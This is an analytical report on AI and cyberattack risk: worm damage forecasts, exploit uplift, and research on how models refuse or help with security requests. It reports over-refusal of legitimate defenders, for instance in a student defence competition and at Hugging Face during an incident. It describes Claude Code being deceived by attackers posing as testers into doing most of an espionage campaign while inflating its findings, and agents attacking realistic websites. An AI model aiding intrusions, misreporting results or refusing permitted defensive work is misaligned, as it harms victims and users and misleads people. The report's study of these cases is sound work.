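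This scenario is cautious, because an AI that helped these hackers would probably help other attackers too. The AI might also help with the rest of the worm. If every professional could build the rest, their chance of an attack would be 21% and the total chance would be about 25%. For a worm that causes $100 billion in damage, the expected damage would then grow by about $20 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti think an AI that writes elite exploits would probably also be good at the other tasks, since both depend on general coding skill.

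The added risk therefore depends heavily on work unrelated to discovering flaws. A request for a worm that wipes files is also much harder to pass off as ordinary security research than a request to find flaws.

The model also treats all members of a class as equally able, so the 25% acts as a one-in-four chance that the whole class can write elite exploits. Taken literally, the 25% means that 2,500 to 25,000 of the 10,000 to 100,000 professionals can write them. If 8% of those people could also build the worm, 200 to 2,000 people could do both. If they are as likely to be willing to attack as their colleagues, the chance that at least one attacks is 3.7%, about twice the 1.7% above. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that it might have been better to include the number of attackers separately.

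### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti also surveyed eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters, people who have done very well in forecasting tournaments, in July and August 2025. A second round in December and January covered only the attackers' abilities and willingness, and four experts and 13 superforecasters answered it.

With these answers in the risk model, the uplift scenario adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from a first major worm. The cautious calculation above gives roughly $1 billion a year if one worm does $100 billion in damage.

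The first round also asked for direct estimates of the risk. The chances without uplift in this table were calculated from the reported increases.

| Direct estimates for 2026 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, without uplift | about 12% | about 5% |
| The same, with uplift | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-destroying worms, without uplift | $15 billion | $10 billion |
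| The same, with uplift | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The chance of a $10 billion worm roughly triples in both groups. The totals in the last two rows are less credible. Halstead and Righetti themselves find the estimates without uplift implausible because they are about ten times the historical average of $1 billion a year. The estimates with uplift probably have the same problem, so the relative increase may be a better guide than the amounts.

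The groups estimate similar increases in risk but start from different baselines. If the experts' median answers replace those in the table of attackers, the chance of a major worm in a year without further progress in AI is about 38%. With the superforecasters' answers it is about 26%, compared with 4% for Halstead and Righetti. Combining medians in this way is only a rough check, but the two higher figures are hard to reconcile with the historical rate of about 13% per year, based on two worms that caused at least $1 billion in damage from 2009 to 2025.

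Much of the disagreement is about whether skilled attackers would want to release a worm. Halstead and Righetti estimate a 4% chance that at least one criminal group or similar team would be willing, while the median expert estimates 60% and the median superforecaster 90%. If AI gave all such groups the ability, the chance of an attack from them each year would be 4% under the first estimate, and an attack would be very likely under the last. Better tests of AI models cannot resolve this disagreement, because it is about what criminals and terrorists want.

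The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. The median expert in the second round gave professionals working alone almost no chance of building the rest of the worm. An elite exploit would then be of little use to them, yet in the first round the median expert's estimate of the risk more than tripled. Some respondents said that the scenario would also imply stronger abilities among more skilled attackers, which may explain part of the increase. The two rounds also involved different numbers of experts, and the median of four people can change a lot when one leaves.

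The survey has other weaknesses. Halstead and Righetti chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. Respondents could not discuss and revise their answers. Nobody will be able to check most of the forecasts, because they depend on a hypothetical test result.

The survey also came before Claude Mythos Preview. At that time, AI models were good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them, and the median respondents expected the uplift scenario around 2030. Halstead and Righetti now think those forecasts were too conservative. They cannot rule out that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would already bring about the scenario if it had no safeguards and anyone could download it.

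No exploit that Anthropic has described so far meets all four conditions for an elite exploit. The FreeBSD exploit comes closest, but far fewer than 10 million systems run FreeBSD. Anthropic's researchers are also experts with large computing budgets, so their results do not show what a moderately skilled hacker could do with the same model.

### Whether the flaw must be unknown

The definition of an elite exploit does not require an unknown flaw, so an exploit for an n-day qualifies as long as it works on more than 10 million machines. The uplift scenario requires hackers to find flaws, but it does not require those flaws to be unknown to everyone else. The estimate therefore mainly concerns the ability to write very powerful exploits, which both sides of the dispute have reason to fear.

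An n-day could be enough for a very large attack. About 400 million computers were vulnerable to EternalBlue before the patch. Halstead and Righetti think that 90% of patches for widely used software now reach users within two weeks to three months. If a similar flaw appeared today and 90% of those machines received the patch, 40 million would remain vulnerable. A worm would not reach all of them, but the attack could still be very large, because 40 million is four times the number that an elite exploit requires and more than the 30 million computers encrypted in the mildest Lloyd's scenario.

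The speed of exploit writing matters more for known flaws than for unknown ones. A hacker who needs three months to exploit a published flaw will find most machines patched, while one who needs only a few hours, as Mythos Preview did in the tests by Xiao and colleagues, could attack nearly every affected machine. With an unknown flaw, the attacker can take months as long as nobody else finds it, and every affected machine is still vulnerable when the attack begins. An unknown flaw still gives the attacker more targets, but the difference shrinks as AI makes exploits for known flaws faster to write.

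Halstead and Righetti expect much of the short-term danger to come from this interval between a patch's release and its installation. They argue that AI speeds up finding flaws, exploiting them and writing patches much more than it speeds up installing patches. Defenders who use AI to find and patch flaws also add to the supply of n-days.

The n-day exploits that Xiao and colleagues obtained were not elite either, since those for Windows require an account on the machine and those for Firefox require the victim to visit a web page. Published tests have therefore not demonstrated the critical ability by either route. A government could also lose another exploit like EternalBlue. Attackers would then not need AI to write one, and AI's main contribution might be to build the rest of the worm before most machines had the patch.

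Attackers may not need an elite exploit. Reviewers suggested to Halstead and Righetti that a worm could carry many weaker exploits for less common programs, spread through popular websites, or rewrite its own code to avoid detection. The first could rely entirely on published flaws. Halstead and Righetti left all three out of their estimates, but say AI might make some of them possible sooner than elite exploits.

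### Harm from many ordinary attacks

Some analysts think the attention to new flaws and worst cases is a mistake. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the urgent problem is "far more mundane": AI makes existing methods faster, cheaper and available to more people, and defenders who prepare for AI-discovered zero-days risk neglecting the attacks they already face.

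The analysis draws on figures from security companies. From 2024 to 2025, CrowdStrike recorded an 89% increase in attacks by adversaries who use AI, and these attacks mostly used existing techniques. Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times more likely to click on phishing emails written by AI. In 2025, 82% of detected intrusions involved no malware. Palo Alto Networks found that weaknesses in how organisations check users' identities played a significant part in almost 90% of the cases it investigated.

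The increase CrowdStrike reported is hard to interpret because it covers only attackers who use AI. The number would rise if existing attackers adopted AI, even if they attacked no more often than before.

CSIS expects mid-level attackers to benefit most, because they know enough to correct an AI model's mistakes but previously lacked the staff to work quickly. One example is a North Korean scheme to get remote jobs at Western technology companies under false identities. The operators used AI to create photographs, disguise their faces in video interviews and do three or four jobs at once. CSIS credits these operations with about $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, but does not say how much they would have obtained without AI.

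That sum is within the $1 billion to $10 billion that AI adds to expected annual damage in the worm model. The two figures are not directly comparable, because stolen money is a gain to the thief as well as a loss to the victim, and because the North Korean figure is a total while the worm figure is an increase due to AI. Even so, ordinary crime could plausibly cost as much in an average year as the added risk of a worm.

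Threats with the same expected annual damage can cause very different kinds of harm. In the worked example, AI added $1.6 billion a year in expected damage from a $100 billion worm. An extra 160 attacks a year costing $10 million each would add the same amount. Those attacks would happen at different times, so a hospital that had to close could send its patients elsewhere. The worm would probably cause no damage in most years, but if it struck, it could close many hospitals on the same day. Someone who wants to reduce the total cost of cybercrime may reasonably put the ordinary attacks first, but this does not make them the greater catastrophic risk. CSIS argues that the ordinary attacks are more urgent, but it does not compare their total cost with that of a worm.

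The analysis dates from shortly after the April 2026 announcement of Mythos Preview, and parts of it are now out of date. It describes autonomous attacks as largely aspirational, but by November Google had found exploit_agent, which worked without human help. The analysis's central claim has held up better, since exploit_agent and ARTEX both rely on known methods.

### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

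All these estimates would be too high if AI helped defenders more than attackers. The main argument for this is that a software maker can search its program for flaws before releasing it. As new versions replace old ones, attackers have fewer flaws left to find. Halstead and Righetti expect this benefit to begin about 6 to 12 months after a new AI tool becomes available, because the makers of the major operating systems release large updates about once a year.

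Defenders also benefit if they find the same flaws as attackers, because each repair then removes a flaw that attackers could have used. This overlap is more likely when both use similar models, although different instructions and tools could lead them to different flaws. The PHP case is some evidence of overlap, because Calif and Wiz separately used AI to find the same underlying problem within a few months of each other.

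Attacks can also force improvements. After the worms of the early 2000s, Microsoft began releasing patches on a regular schedule and made updates the default in Windows XP, which raised the share of users with up-to-date machines from 5% to 90%. Such changes help in the long run, but they come too late for the victims of the first attack.

Getting patches installed is the main obstacle in the short run. Halstead and Righetti expect a new model that is better at finding and exploiting flaws to increase the risk of worms for two weeks to three months, unless governments or companies speed up patching. They consider the longer-term effect uncertain. It depends on how many flaws AI keeps finding in existing software, how much new software is written, and how much of that is checked before release.

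Potter and colleagues found a similar expectation when they surveyed specialists in AI and security. On average, respondents expected AI to favour attackers by 31.7% within two years, 12.8% within five and 0.46% within ten. Only 34 people completed the survey, and the researchers recruited them through colleagues, so these figures are far too precise. The trend is still informative. Respondents expected the attackers' advantage to nearly disappear within ten years, but they did not expect defenders to overtake them in that time.

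Potter and colleagues also reviewed research published up to August 2025 and found no measurable effect of AI on developing or installing patches. AI systems have since helped to write more patches, but owners still have to install them. If defenders find new flaws before attackers do, known flaws on unpatched machines could therefore make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

According to CSIS, defenders have another advantage because many of Mythos Preview's most serious exploits were chains, and blocking any necessary step stops the attack. A company that divides its network into separate parts and limits what each account can do may stop an attack without knowing which flaw started it.

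### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

AI companies publish safety policies that set out which abilities they consider dangerous enough to need special precautions. According to Halstead and Righetti, OpenAI and Google DeepMind include cyberattacks in these policies, but Anthropic's 2026 policy does not. Even so, Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to about 150 vetted organisations as a precaution.

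The level of damage that counts as catastrophic also varies. California's AI safety law, SB 53, sets the threshold at $1 billion, while OpenAI's 2025 framework covers abilities that could cause more than $100 billion in damage. Halstead and Righetti's estimates put WannaCry roughly at California's threshold and NotPetya well above it, but both far below OpenAI's. Two of the three Lloyd's scenarios exceed OpenAI's threshold.

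A dollar figure alone does not distinguish between known and unknown flaws, so companies also have to decide which abilities to test for. A test that measured only the ability to discover new flaws would miss a model that could turn a Windows patch into a worm within a day. The uplift scenario would catch such a model if the exploit met the four conditions, because the scenario limits time and skill but does not require the flaw to be secret. It would still miss a model that helped criminals carry out thousands of ordinary attacks, since none of these needs an exploit that works on 10 million machines.

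## What refusals triggered by familiar terms catch and miss

AI companies can try to keep these abilities from attackers by training their models to refuse. A company shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with answers, then adjusts it until its replies resemble the examples. The examples don't mark which part of a request makes it harmful, so the model can learn to refuse because of wording that just happened to appear in the harmful requests. Computer security defenders use much of the same wording as attackers.

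### How refusals come to depend on wording

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, took harmful requests from a training set and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite them so that only the harmless parts remained. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents, for instance, became one for help opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. They then trained a version of the model Llama 3 whose earlier safety training someone had removed. Training of this kind tries to minimise

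L = α × E(harmful) + (1 − α) × E(ordinary),

where E(harmful) is the model's error on requests it should refuse, E(ordinary) is its error on requests it should answer, and α is the weight given to refusing. With α at 1, so that only the harmful examples counted, the trained model refused all of the harmless rewrites, compared with 3.6% before training. With α at 0.2 it still refused 71%. Looser paraphrases of the rewrites led to fewer refusals, down to 45% at that setting, which suggests that the model refused whatever resembled its training examples.

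Adding ordinary examples on unrelated subjects did little to stop the model from refusing harmless requests. After training that included about 22,000 such examples, it refused 96% of a set of school maths problems. With 248 harmless examples modelled on the harmful ones, it refused 1%. But it also became somewhat less safe, answering about 2% to 8% of harmful requests in three tests, compared with at most 1.4%.

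Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trace part of the problem to the stock phrases that open most refusals in training data. They trained small models on the same requests and changed only the replies. When the replies gave an apology followed by a reason, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 39% of harmless questions that sound alarming, and refused, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon. When the replies gave only the reason, it answered 71%. Without the apology, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 2% to 6% in one test and stayed at 2% in another.

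Neither experiment was about computer security, and commercial models are trained far more elaborately, so the percentages may not apply to those models. But the experiments show how a model can learn to rely on markers without anyone intending it.

A plain keyword filter blocks every request that contains a listed word and lets everything else through. A filter for "exploit" would stop the tester at the invented file-exchange company, but not the attacker who asks for a code review. Anyone with the list can predict what the filter will do. A model with a learned association has no list, and may answer one request that contains "exploit" and refuse another that doesn't, depending on the rest of the wording.

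### Requests from a student competition

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024), in *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of tests from Meta, defined the false refusal rate as the share of harmless requests that a model declines because it mistakes them for dangerous ones. When given harmless requests written to sound malicious, several models declined fewer than 15%, while one declined 70%. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of 13 collections of malicious coding requests, later tests adopted this approach of weighing safety against usefulness.

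*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI data company Scale AI, analysed 2,390 real exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. There, student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender in this authorised exercise, so every refusal was a false positive. The models were all from 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2%, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which anyone can download, 6.6%.

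| Requests from defenders | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With one of 11 sensitive terms, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| With none of these terms | 11.2% |
| With a sign of authorisation | 21.8% |
| With no such sign | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making a computer's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
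| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused requests containing a listed sensitive term 2.72 times as often as other requests. The published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained such a term, and that the models refused about 36 of them. The other 255 or so refusals were for requests with none of the listed terms, so a keyword filter using this list would have behaved very differently from the models.

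Campbell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by training simple programs to predict which requests the models had refused. A program given only whether a request contained sensitive terms or signs of authorisation scored 0.572, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. One that used a numerical summary of the request's overall meaning scored 0.827. The models had apparently learned to refuse requests that resembled harmful ones in general, and a sensitive term increased the resemblance.

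The most surprising result is that students who mentioned the competition or said they were on the defending team got more refusals than those who did not. When Campbell and colleagues removed these signs of authorisation from the requests, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. They suggest that the models had learned to treat such claims as suspect because attackers often make them falsely. The study's highest refusal rate, 50% for requests with both a sensitive term and a sign of authorisation, is weak evidence because, judging by the other figures, there were only about ten such requests.

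The study's method of counting refusals was also flawed. A program classed a reply as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, including "potentially dangerous" and "could be used for". A helpful answer about securing a server or analysing malware might well contain one of these phrases, which could partly explain the high refusal rates for those tasks. When three of the researchers read 200 replies, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had counted 50%.

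The study also cannot show that the sensitive terms caused the refusals. Its summary describes requests with and without such terms as equivalent in meaning, but the main comparison is between different requests, and students who wrote "payload" may have wanted riskier help. The study does not report whether refusals lowered the teams' scores. It includes no attackers, so it cannot show whether the models refused attackers more often than defenders.

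### Agents that refuse a web address

An AI agent can look at the target before deciding whether to refuse, so it can gather more information than a chatbot. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use this information. They gave eight models 29 challenges involving website flaws. All the challenges concerned government, healthcare, power or transport, where the researchers think an AI agent should never help with an attack.

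Twenty of the challenges used planted flaws, and each came in a simple and a realistic version. In the simple version, the agent got a bare test page on the researchers' own machine. The page sometimes appeared under a real organisation's web address, but attacking it could harm nobody, so any refusal was unwarranted. In the realistic version, the agent saw the organisation's actual website, plus a page the researchers had added with the same flaw. In the remaining nine challenges, the agent looked at a real website and wrote a plan for testing it, without attacking anything. Each model tried every challenge five times.

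| Refusal rate | Test page under a real address | Planted flaw in a real website | Plan for testing a real website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 100% | 21% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less | 0% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less | 4% |

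Most models therefore refused to attack the harmless page but attacked the realistic one. The conference's listing for *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* says six of the eight models never refused on real systems, but in the paper's results, only three had a refusal rate of exactly zero in the realistic version.

Jones and colleagues conclude that the models decided whether to refuse almost entirely on the basis of the request, including the address written in it. After a first look at the sites in the planning challenges, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 95% of them as real but refused none of the tasks. In the realistic version, an agent examined the site and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs.

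The table does not isolate the effect of the website, because the request changed too. In the two realistic kinds of challenge, the request was longer and read like a professional assignment, and the reasons the models gave afterwards suggest that this mattered a great deal. Whether the models were wrong to help is also debatable, because professional testers send such requests and an agent cannot reliably check whether they have permission. A rule that agents must always refuse in these four sectors would stop a hospital from using one to test its own website.

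*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that refusal is a poor basis for agent safety, because models tuned to surface features block harmless actions and miss dangerous ones that lack the expected cues. The results from Jones and colleagues fit this argument well, at least for models from late 2025 and early 2026.

### Newer models and company filters

Commercial models are much stricter in the newest measurements. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026) tested ten models on 430 tasks built from published flaws and security puzzles. For each task, an agent had to do three things separately: find and explain a flaw in the source code, write a proof of concept, and write a working exploit. It received a description of the flaw only for the proof of concept and the exploit. Three specialists rated how far each proof of concept would take an attacker.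 The paper counted all requests for explanations and for the 157 less dangerous proofs of concept as safe, and all other requests as risky.

Five of the seven commercial models declined every risky request, but they also declined between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The other two were poor at telling levels of danger apart. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, declined 93% of the less dangerous proofs of concept but only 76% of the more dangerous ones. The three models that anyone can download each declined at most ten of 1,290 requests.

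The companies' classifiers, which block a request or pass it to another model, accounted for 99.5% of the commercial models' refusals, rather than the models themselves. Moving the decision out of the model has thus made blocking much more consistent, but it has not solved the problem of false refusals. GPT-6 Astra came closest to a simple rule that permits explanations and forbids demonstrations. It declined only five of the 430 requests for an explanation, but every request for a proof of concept, however harmless. In 12 cases, the block came too late, after Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had saved a working proof of concept or exploit.

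Saebo and colleagues also added a plausible reason for the request, such as coursework or defensive work, to 50 of the tasks. Three of the five models hardly changed. Claude Opus 5.5 helped with fewer safe requests, much as the students' models did in 2024, but the share of risky requests that GPT-5.6 Terra declined fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%, depending on the reason. The effect of claiming a legitimate purpose therefore differs between models, and neither change helps defenders without also creating a risk or another drawback.

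These results come from a single run of each model. The danger ratings are also debatable, since pairs of specialists agreed on whether a proof of concept was dangerous only 82% of the time. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier tests for labelling requests safe or unsafe with too little justification, and proposes scoring the content of the requests instead.

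### How much refusing known material prevents

The stricter commercial models will now probably refuse an unskilled person who describes a flaw and asks plainly for an exploit. A request for well-known ransomware by name should be at least as easy to recognise. People who think the main danger is the reuse of known malware and published flaws can reasonably count these refusals as a success.

But much of this material is available without AI. Ransomware is cheap to buy, and anyone can download EternalBlue or ARTEX. A name usually becomes a reliable marker because the threat has been public for some time, and by then copies are often public too. AI may therefore add least to the requests that are easiest to catch.

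Recently published flaws are an important exception. A new CVE number is also a marker, but there may be no public exploit yet, so AI help in writing one adds more than it would if an exploit were already available. Refusing could delay an attacker while users install the patch, but only if the request contains a marker.

The best reply to the argument from availability is that attackers who have an exploit may still be unable to use it. The WannaCry attackers had a finished exploit but botched the payment system, and in the worked example, the risk of a worm depended heavily on who could build the rest of it. If attackers often fail to adapt and deploy the exploits they have, a model that refuses to help with those steps could prevent real harm.

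An experiment by Saebo and colleagues supports part of this. They asked two downloadable models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Pro, to write exploits with and without a working proof of concept from one of the two more dangerous grades. With the proof of concept, DeepSeek's successes rose from 29 to 43 out of 51, and MiMo's from 32 to 44. So an attacker who already has public code can still benefit from a model that develops it further. Some of the gain is less impressive, because proofs of concept of the highest grade already do nearly everything an exploit does.

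The same experiment shows a limit of refusals. Attackers can run both models privately, and both models succeeded more than half the time even without the proof of concept. According to *The safety penalty*, a post by Cisco Talos, the network company Cisco's security research team, state-backed attackers moved to such models after being banned by AI companies. The operator of the exploit_agent system also ran some of its models locally.

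Some evidence suggests that attackers still want the best commercial models. Google described the price of these models as one of the main barriers attackers face, and price would hardly matter if free models worked just as well. Refusals by the best models are therefore likely to matter most for work that free models cannot yet do. Free models can probably already write known malware, but they may not yet be able to combine several flaws into a new attack chain, and requests for that kind of work need not contain familiar terms.

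An attacker can ask for much of the help needed to adapt and deploy malware without using familiar terms. They can ask why a program crashes on an older version of Windows, or how to install software on many machines at once, without saying what the software does. Refusals can still hinder steps that are harder to disguise, such as making a worm destroy backups.

The share of requests a model refuses is therefore a poor measure of the attacks it prevents. Suppose 100 people ask for a named ransomware program and the model refuses 95, but 90 of those then buy or download it. The refusals have stopped five people. Suppose another 100 people already have the program but cannot make it work, and the model recognises and refuses only 20 of their requests. If ten of those 20 people cannot get help elsewhere, the refusals have stopped ten people. These numbers are invented, and none of the studies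 above followed refused users to see what they did next.

The results in *CyberDualEval* are more worrying for unknown flaws. Of the three requests, finding and explaining a flaw without a description is the closest to searching for a zero-day, although the flaws in the test were already public and the models may have seen some of them in training. GPT-6 Astra accepted nearly all of these requests, and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted about half. Defenders need this help to repair their software, which is a good reason to allow it. But a classifier that allows it can block every exploit and still let a model help with the first step towards a new attack.

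Blocking that step as well would hurt defenders, who already lose time to refusals. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. According to Cisco Talos, Hugging Face's usual commercial model refused to help investigate, and the company had to switch to the downloadable GLM-5.2, which delayed its response. Hugging Face could make the switch because running such models is its business, but most organisations under attack would have had nobody who knew how.

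## Why attackers' and defenders' requests look alike

In much of the work on software flaws, attackers and defenders ask an AI model for the same things, because both need to know where a program is weak and whether the weakness is real. They differ in how they use the answer, and the AI company often never sees that use. This makes it hard for a classifier to stop attackers without also hindering defenders.

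### Three ordinary requests

Suppose three people are interested in the invented file-exchange program. One maintains it, a hospital pays another to test its software, and the third wants to steal the hospital's files. Each could send an AI model the requests in this table, word for word.

| Request | Why a maintainer sends it | Why a paid tester sends it | Why an attacker sends it |
|---|---|---|---|
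| Review this code for flaws | To fix errors before the next release | To warn the hospital about errors the maker missed | To find a way in that nobody has patched |
| Confirm that this crash is a security problem | To decide which of many crash reports to deal with first | To avoid giving the client a false alarm | To avoid wasting weeks on a harmless crash |
| Explain what this patch changed | To add the same fix to an older version | To check that the fix is complete and tell the hospital how urgent it is | To learn which flaw is still open on machines without the update |

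None of these requests mentions a threat or asks for an exploit, so none would probably trigger a refusal based on markers. The patch request concerns a public flaw, so markers can be missing for known vulnerabilities as well as zero-days. A volunteer adding a Linux fix to an older kernel may start with the same kind of comparison that exploit_agent made.

Attackers' and defenders' later requests differ more. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, a paper mainly from the AI security company Irregular, illustrates this with several versions of a request to scan a private program. Scanning for syntax errors doesn't help an attacker, scanning for common security flaws helps a little, and writing exploits for those flaws helps a lot. If the model also found vulnerable machines on the internet and attacked them, it would have done nearly all of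 the attacker's work. Hardly any defender would ask for that, but a security tester might well ask for the exploits, because clients often want proof that a flaw can be exploited.

Anyone could request the scan for flaws, and the paper accepts that nobody can reliably infer a sender's intent from the request alone. It therefore ignores the stated purpose, which can be misleading, and scores what the answer would do. In one of its examples, three leading models refused to search a company's cloud storage for passwords, download them and delete the logs when the request began with an openly malicious purpose, but agreed to the same actions when it began differently. The actions alone should have raised doubts, since defenders rarely need to delete logs. Attackers' and defenders' requests therefore do not always look alike. They are most similar early on, when someone is looking for a flaw or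 trying to understand one.

### How much a request reveals

How much a request reveals about its sender depends on how often each group sends it. Before reading a request, a company may have some idea of how many malicious requests it receives for each legitimate one. These are the prior odds. After reading it,

odds that the sender is malicious = prior odds × (how often attackers send this request ÷ how often defenders send it).

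"How often" means the share of each group's requests, not the total number.

In an invented example, a company receives 1,000,000 requests about computer security, and 1,000 of them are malicious. Its filter flags 90% of the malicious requests and 5% of the rest.

| Invented example | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 49,950 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 949,050 |

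Only 900 of the 50,850 flagged requests, about 1.8%, are malicious. The formula gives the same result. The prior odds are 1 to 999, and the filter is 18 times as likely to flag a malicious request as a legitimate one, so the odds after a flag are 18 to 999, or about 1 to 55. The filter is fairly accurate, but most of its flags are wrong because defenders greatly outnumber attackers. For most flagged requests to be malicious, the filter would have to flag fewer than about one in 1,100 legitimate requests while still catching 90% of malicious ones.

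When attackers and defenders send the same text equally often, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 999. Reading the request more carefully or using a more capable classifier would not help, because the text contains no information about which group sent it.

The ratio can also change once attackers learn which terms trigger the filter. Suppose they stop using those terms, so that the filter flags only 5% of their requests, the same share as for everyone else. It then flags 50 malicious requests along with the same 49,950 legitimate ones. Malicious requests now make up 0.1% of those flagged, which is what the company would expect if it picked requests at random. Defenders, who have no reason to disguise what they are doing, get as many false refusals as before.

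Whether to refuse depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as well as on the share of requests that are malicious. If there is one attacker for every 55 defenders, refusing every flagged request is worthwhile when helping one attacker does more than about 55 times as much harm as turning away one defender. This could easily be true of an exploit that lets a worm infect millions of machines, but is much less likely for an explanation of a crash. The calculation assumes that a refused attacker cannot get the same help elsewhere.

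Real figures for how often attackers send a request relative to defenders are hard to find. Anthropic and Google have published accounts of misuse that describe what attackers asked for, but not how often legitimate users ask for the same things. *A Content-Based Framework* asks experts how often legitimate users would send a request, but does not estimate how often attackers would. It treats rarity as only a weak sign of malice, because some legitimate tasks, such as installing a new security certificate, are also rare. Under the formula, a rare request is suspicious only if attackers send it more often than defenders do. The paper suggests adding an estimate of malicious use, since the ratio may matter more than the defenders' frequency alone.

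### Attackers who posed as testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming agent Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

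The operators claimed to work for legitimate security companies and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. Large tasks can be divided into parts that each look harmless, and Anthropic says every task the group's software gave Claude appeared legitimate on its own. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw, building an exploit and using it to get in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

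The group's tools would not have identified it as an attacker either. It relied overwhelmingly on freely available penetration testing programs, such as network scanners and password crackers, and the software it wrote itself mainly connected these programs to Claude. According to Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, defenders and attackers regularly use the same basic tools, and only the operator's intention makes the result harmful or beneficial.

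Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check its results. An attacker may therefore ask a model to confirm a finding for the same practical reason as a maintainer sorting crash reports, which is to rule out false ones.

Anthropic says that Claude discovered flaws in the targets' systems, but does not say whether any were unknown to the software's maker. The campaign is therefore good evidence that attackers can pass as testers, but not that they used AI to find a zero-day. The evidence also comes from Anthropic itself, which names no victims and lists no technical traces that outsiders could check.

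Two cases resemble the three example requests more closely. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported them in May 2026 in an account of attackers linked to China and North Korea. A group called UNC2814 told Google's Gemini model to act as a senior security auditor or an expert in compiled code. The group wanted help finding flaws in the built-in software of TP-Link routers and in programs that use a particular file-transfer protocol. In one request, the sender claimed to be auditing a device for flaws that would let an outsider run code without logging in. Google calls such stories false, but the technical details may well have been true, and an independent researcher examining the same router could have sent an identical request.

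APT45, by contrast, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check that exploits for them worked. These requests probably contained markers, but a company that sells vulnerability scanners also has to work through a large number of published flaws and test which ones attackers can exploit, so even the volume does not prove malice. Google does not explain how it connected the prompts to APT45. It may have relied more on what it already knew about the group than on the wording of the prompts.

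Other attackers drew directly on defenders' work. They experimented with a public collection of more than 85,000 real flaws that a Chinese bug bounty platform gathered between 2010 and 2016. According to Google, such data can help a model recognise logic errors it might otherwise overlook.

Some government-backed attackers have pretended to be students. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* describes attackers posing as participants in capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants solve security puzzles. Such false claims may explain why the models Campbell and colleagues studied were more likely to refuse genuine students who mentioned their competition.

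### What context can reveal

People who are more optimistic about detection reply that the requests look alike mainly because they are compared without their context, which a company can take into account. Irregular recommends also considering how long someone has used the system, how their requests have developed and how recently a flaw was published. A new user who immediately asks for advanced exploitation techniques may deserve more suspicion than someone with a long record of defensive research.

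The formula supports this argument, because each additional signal can multiply the odds again. In the invented example, suppose that 40% of the flagged malicious requests and 2% of the flagged legitimate ones come from accounts that are also active against several unrelated companies. Selecting only these requests leaves 360 malicious and 999 legitimate ones, which raises the malicious share from 1.8% to about 26%. But 640 of the original 1,000 malicious requests are now missed. The second signal also has to add new information, because it would not change the odds if it merely reflected the wording that triggered the filter.

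Once an attack has begun, the target can be a strong sign of malicious intent. GTG-1002 targeted companies and governments in several countries at once, which would be unusual but not impossible for a security testing firm. But a request to review code need not mention a target, and an attacker who finds a flaw can choose the victims months later. Knowing the target also helps only if the model acts on it, and the agents that Jones and colleagues tested usually recognised real websites but seldom refused to attack them.

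Ownership of the code is less helpful for telling attackers from defenders. Anyone may read open-source software, and outsiders find many of its flaws. Independent researchers also take apart the software in devices they have bought, and the UNC2814 operators appeared to be doing the same. A request to examine somebody else's private code is more suspicious, but a model that receives only the code may be unable to tell an employee's copy from a stolen one.

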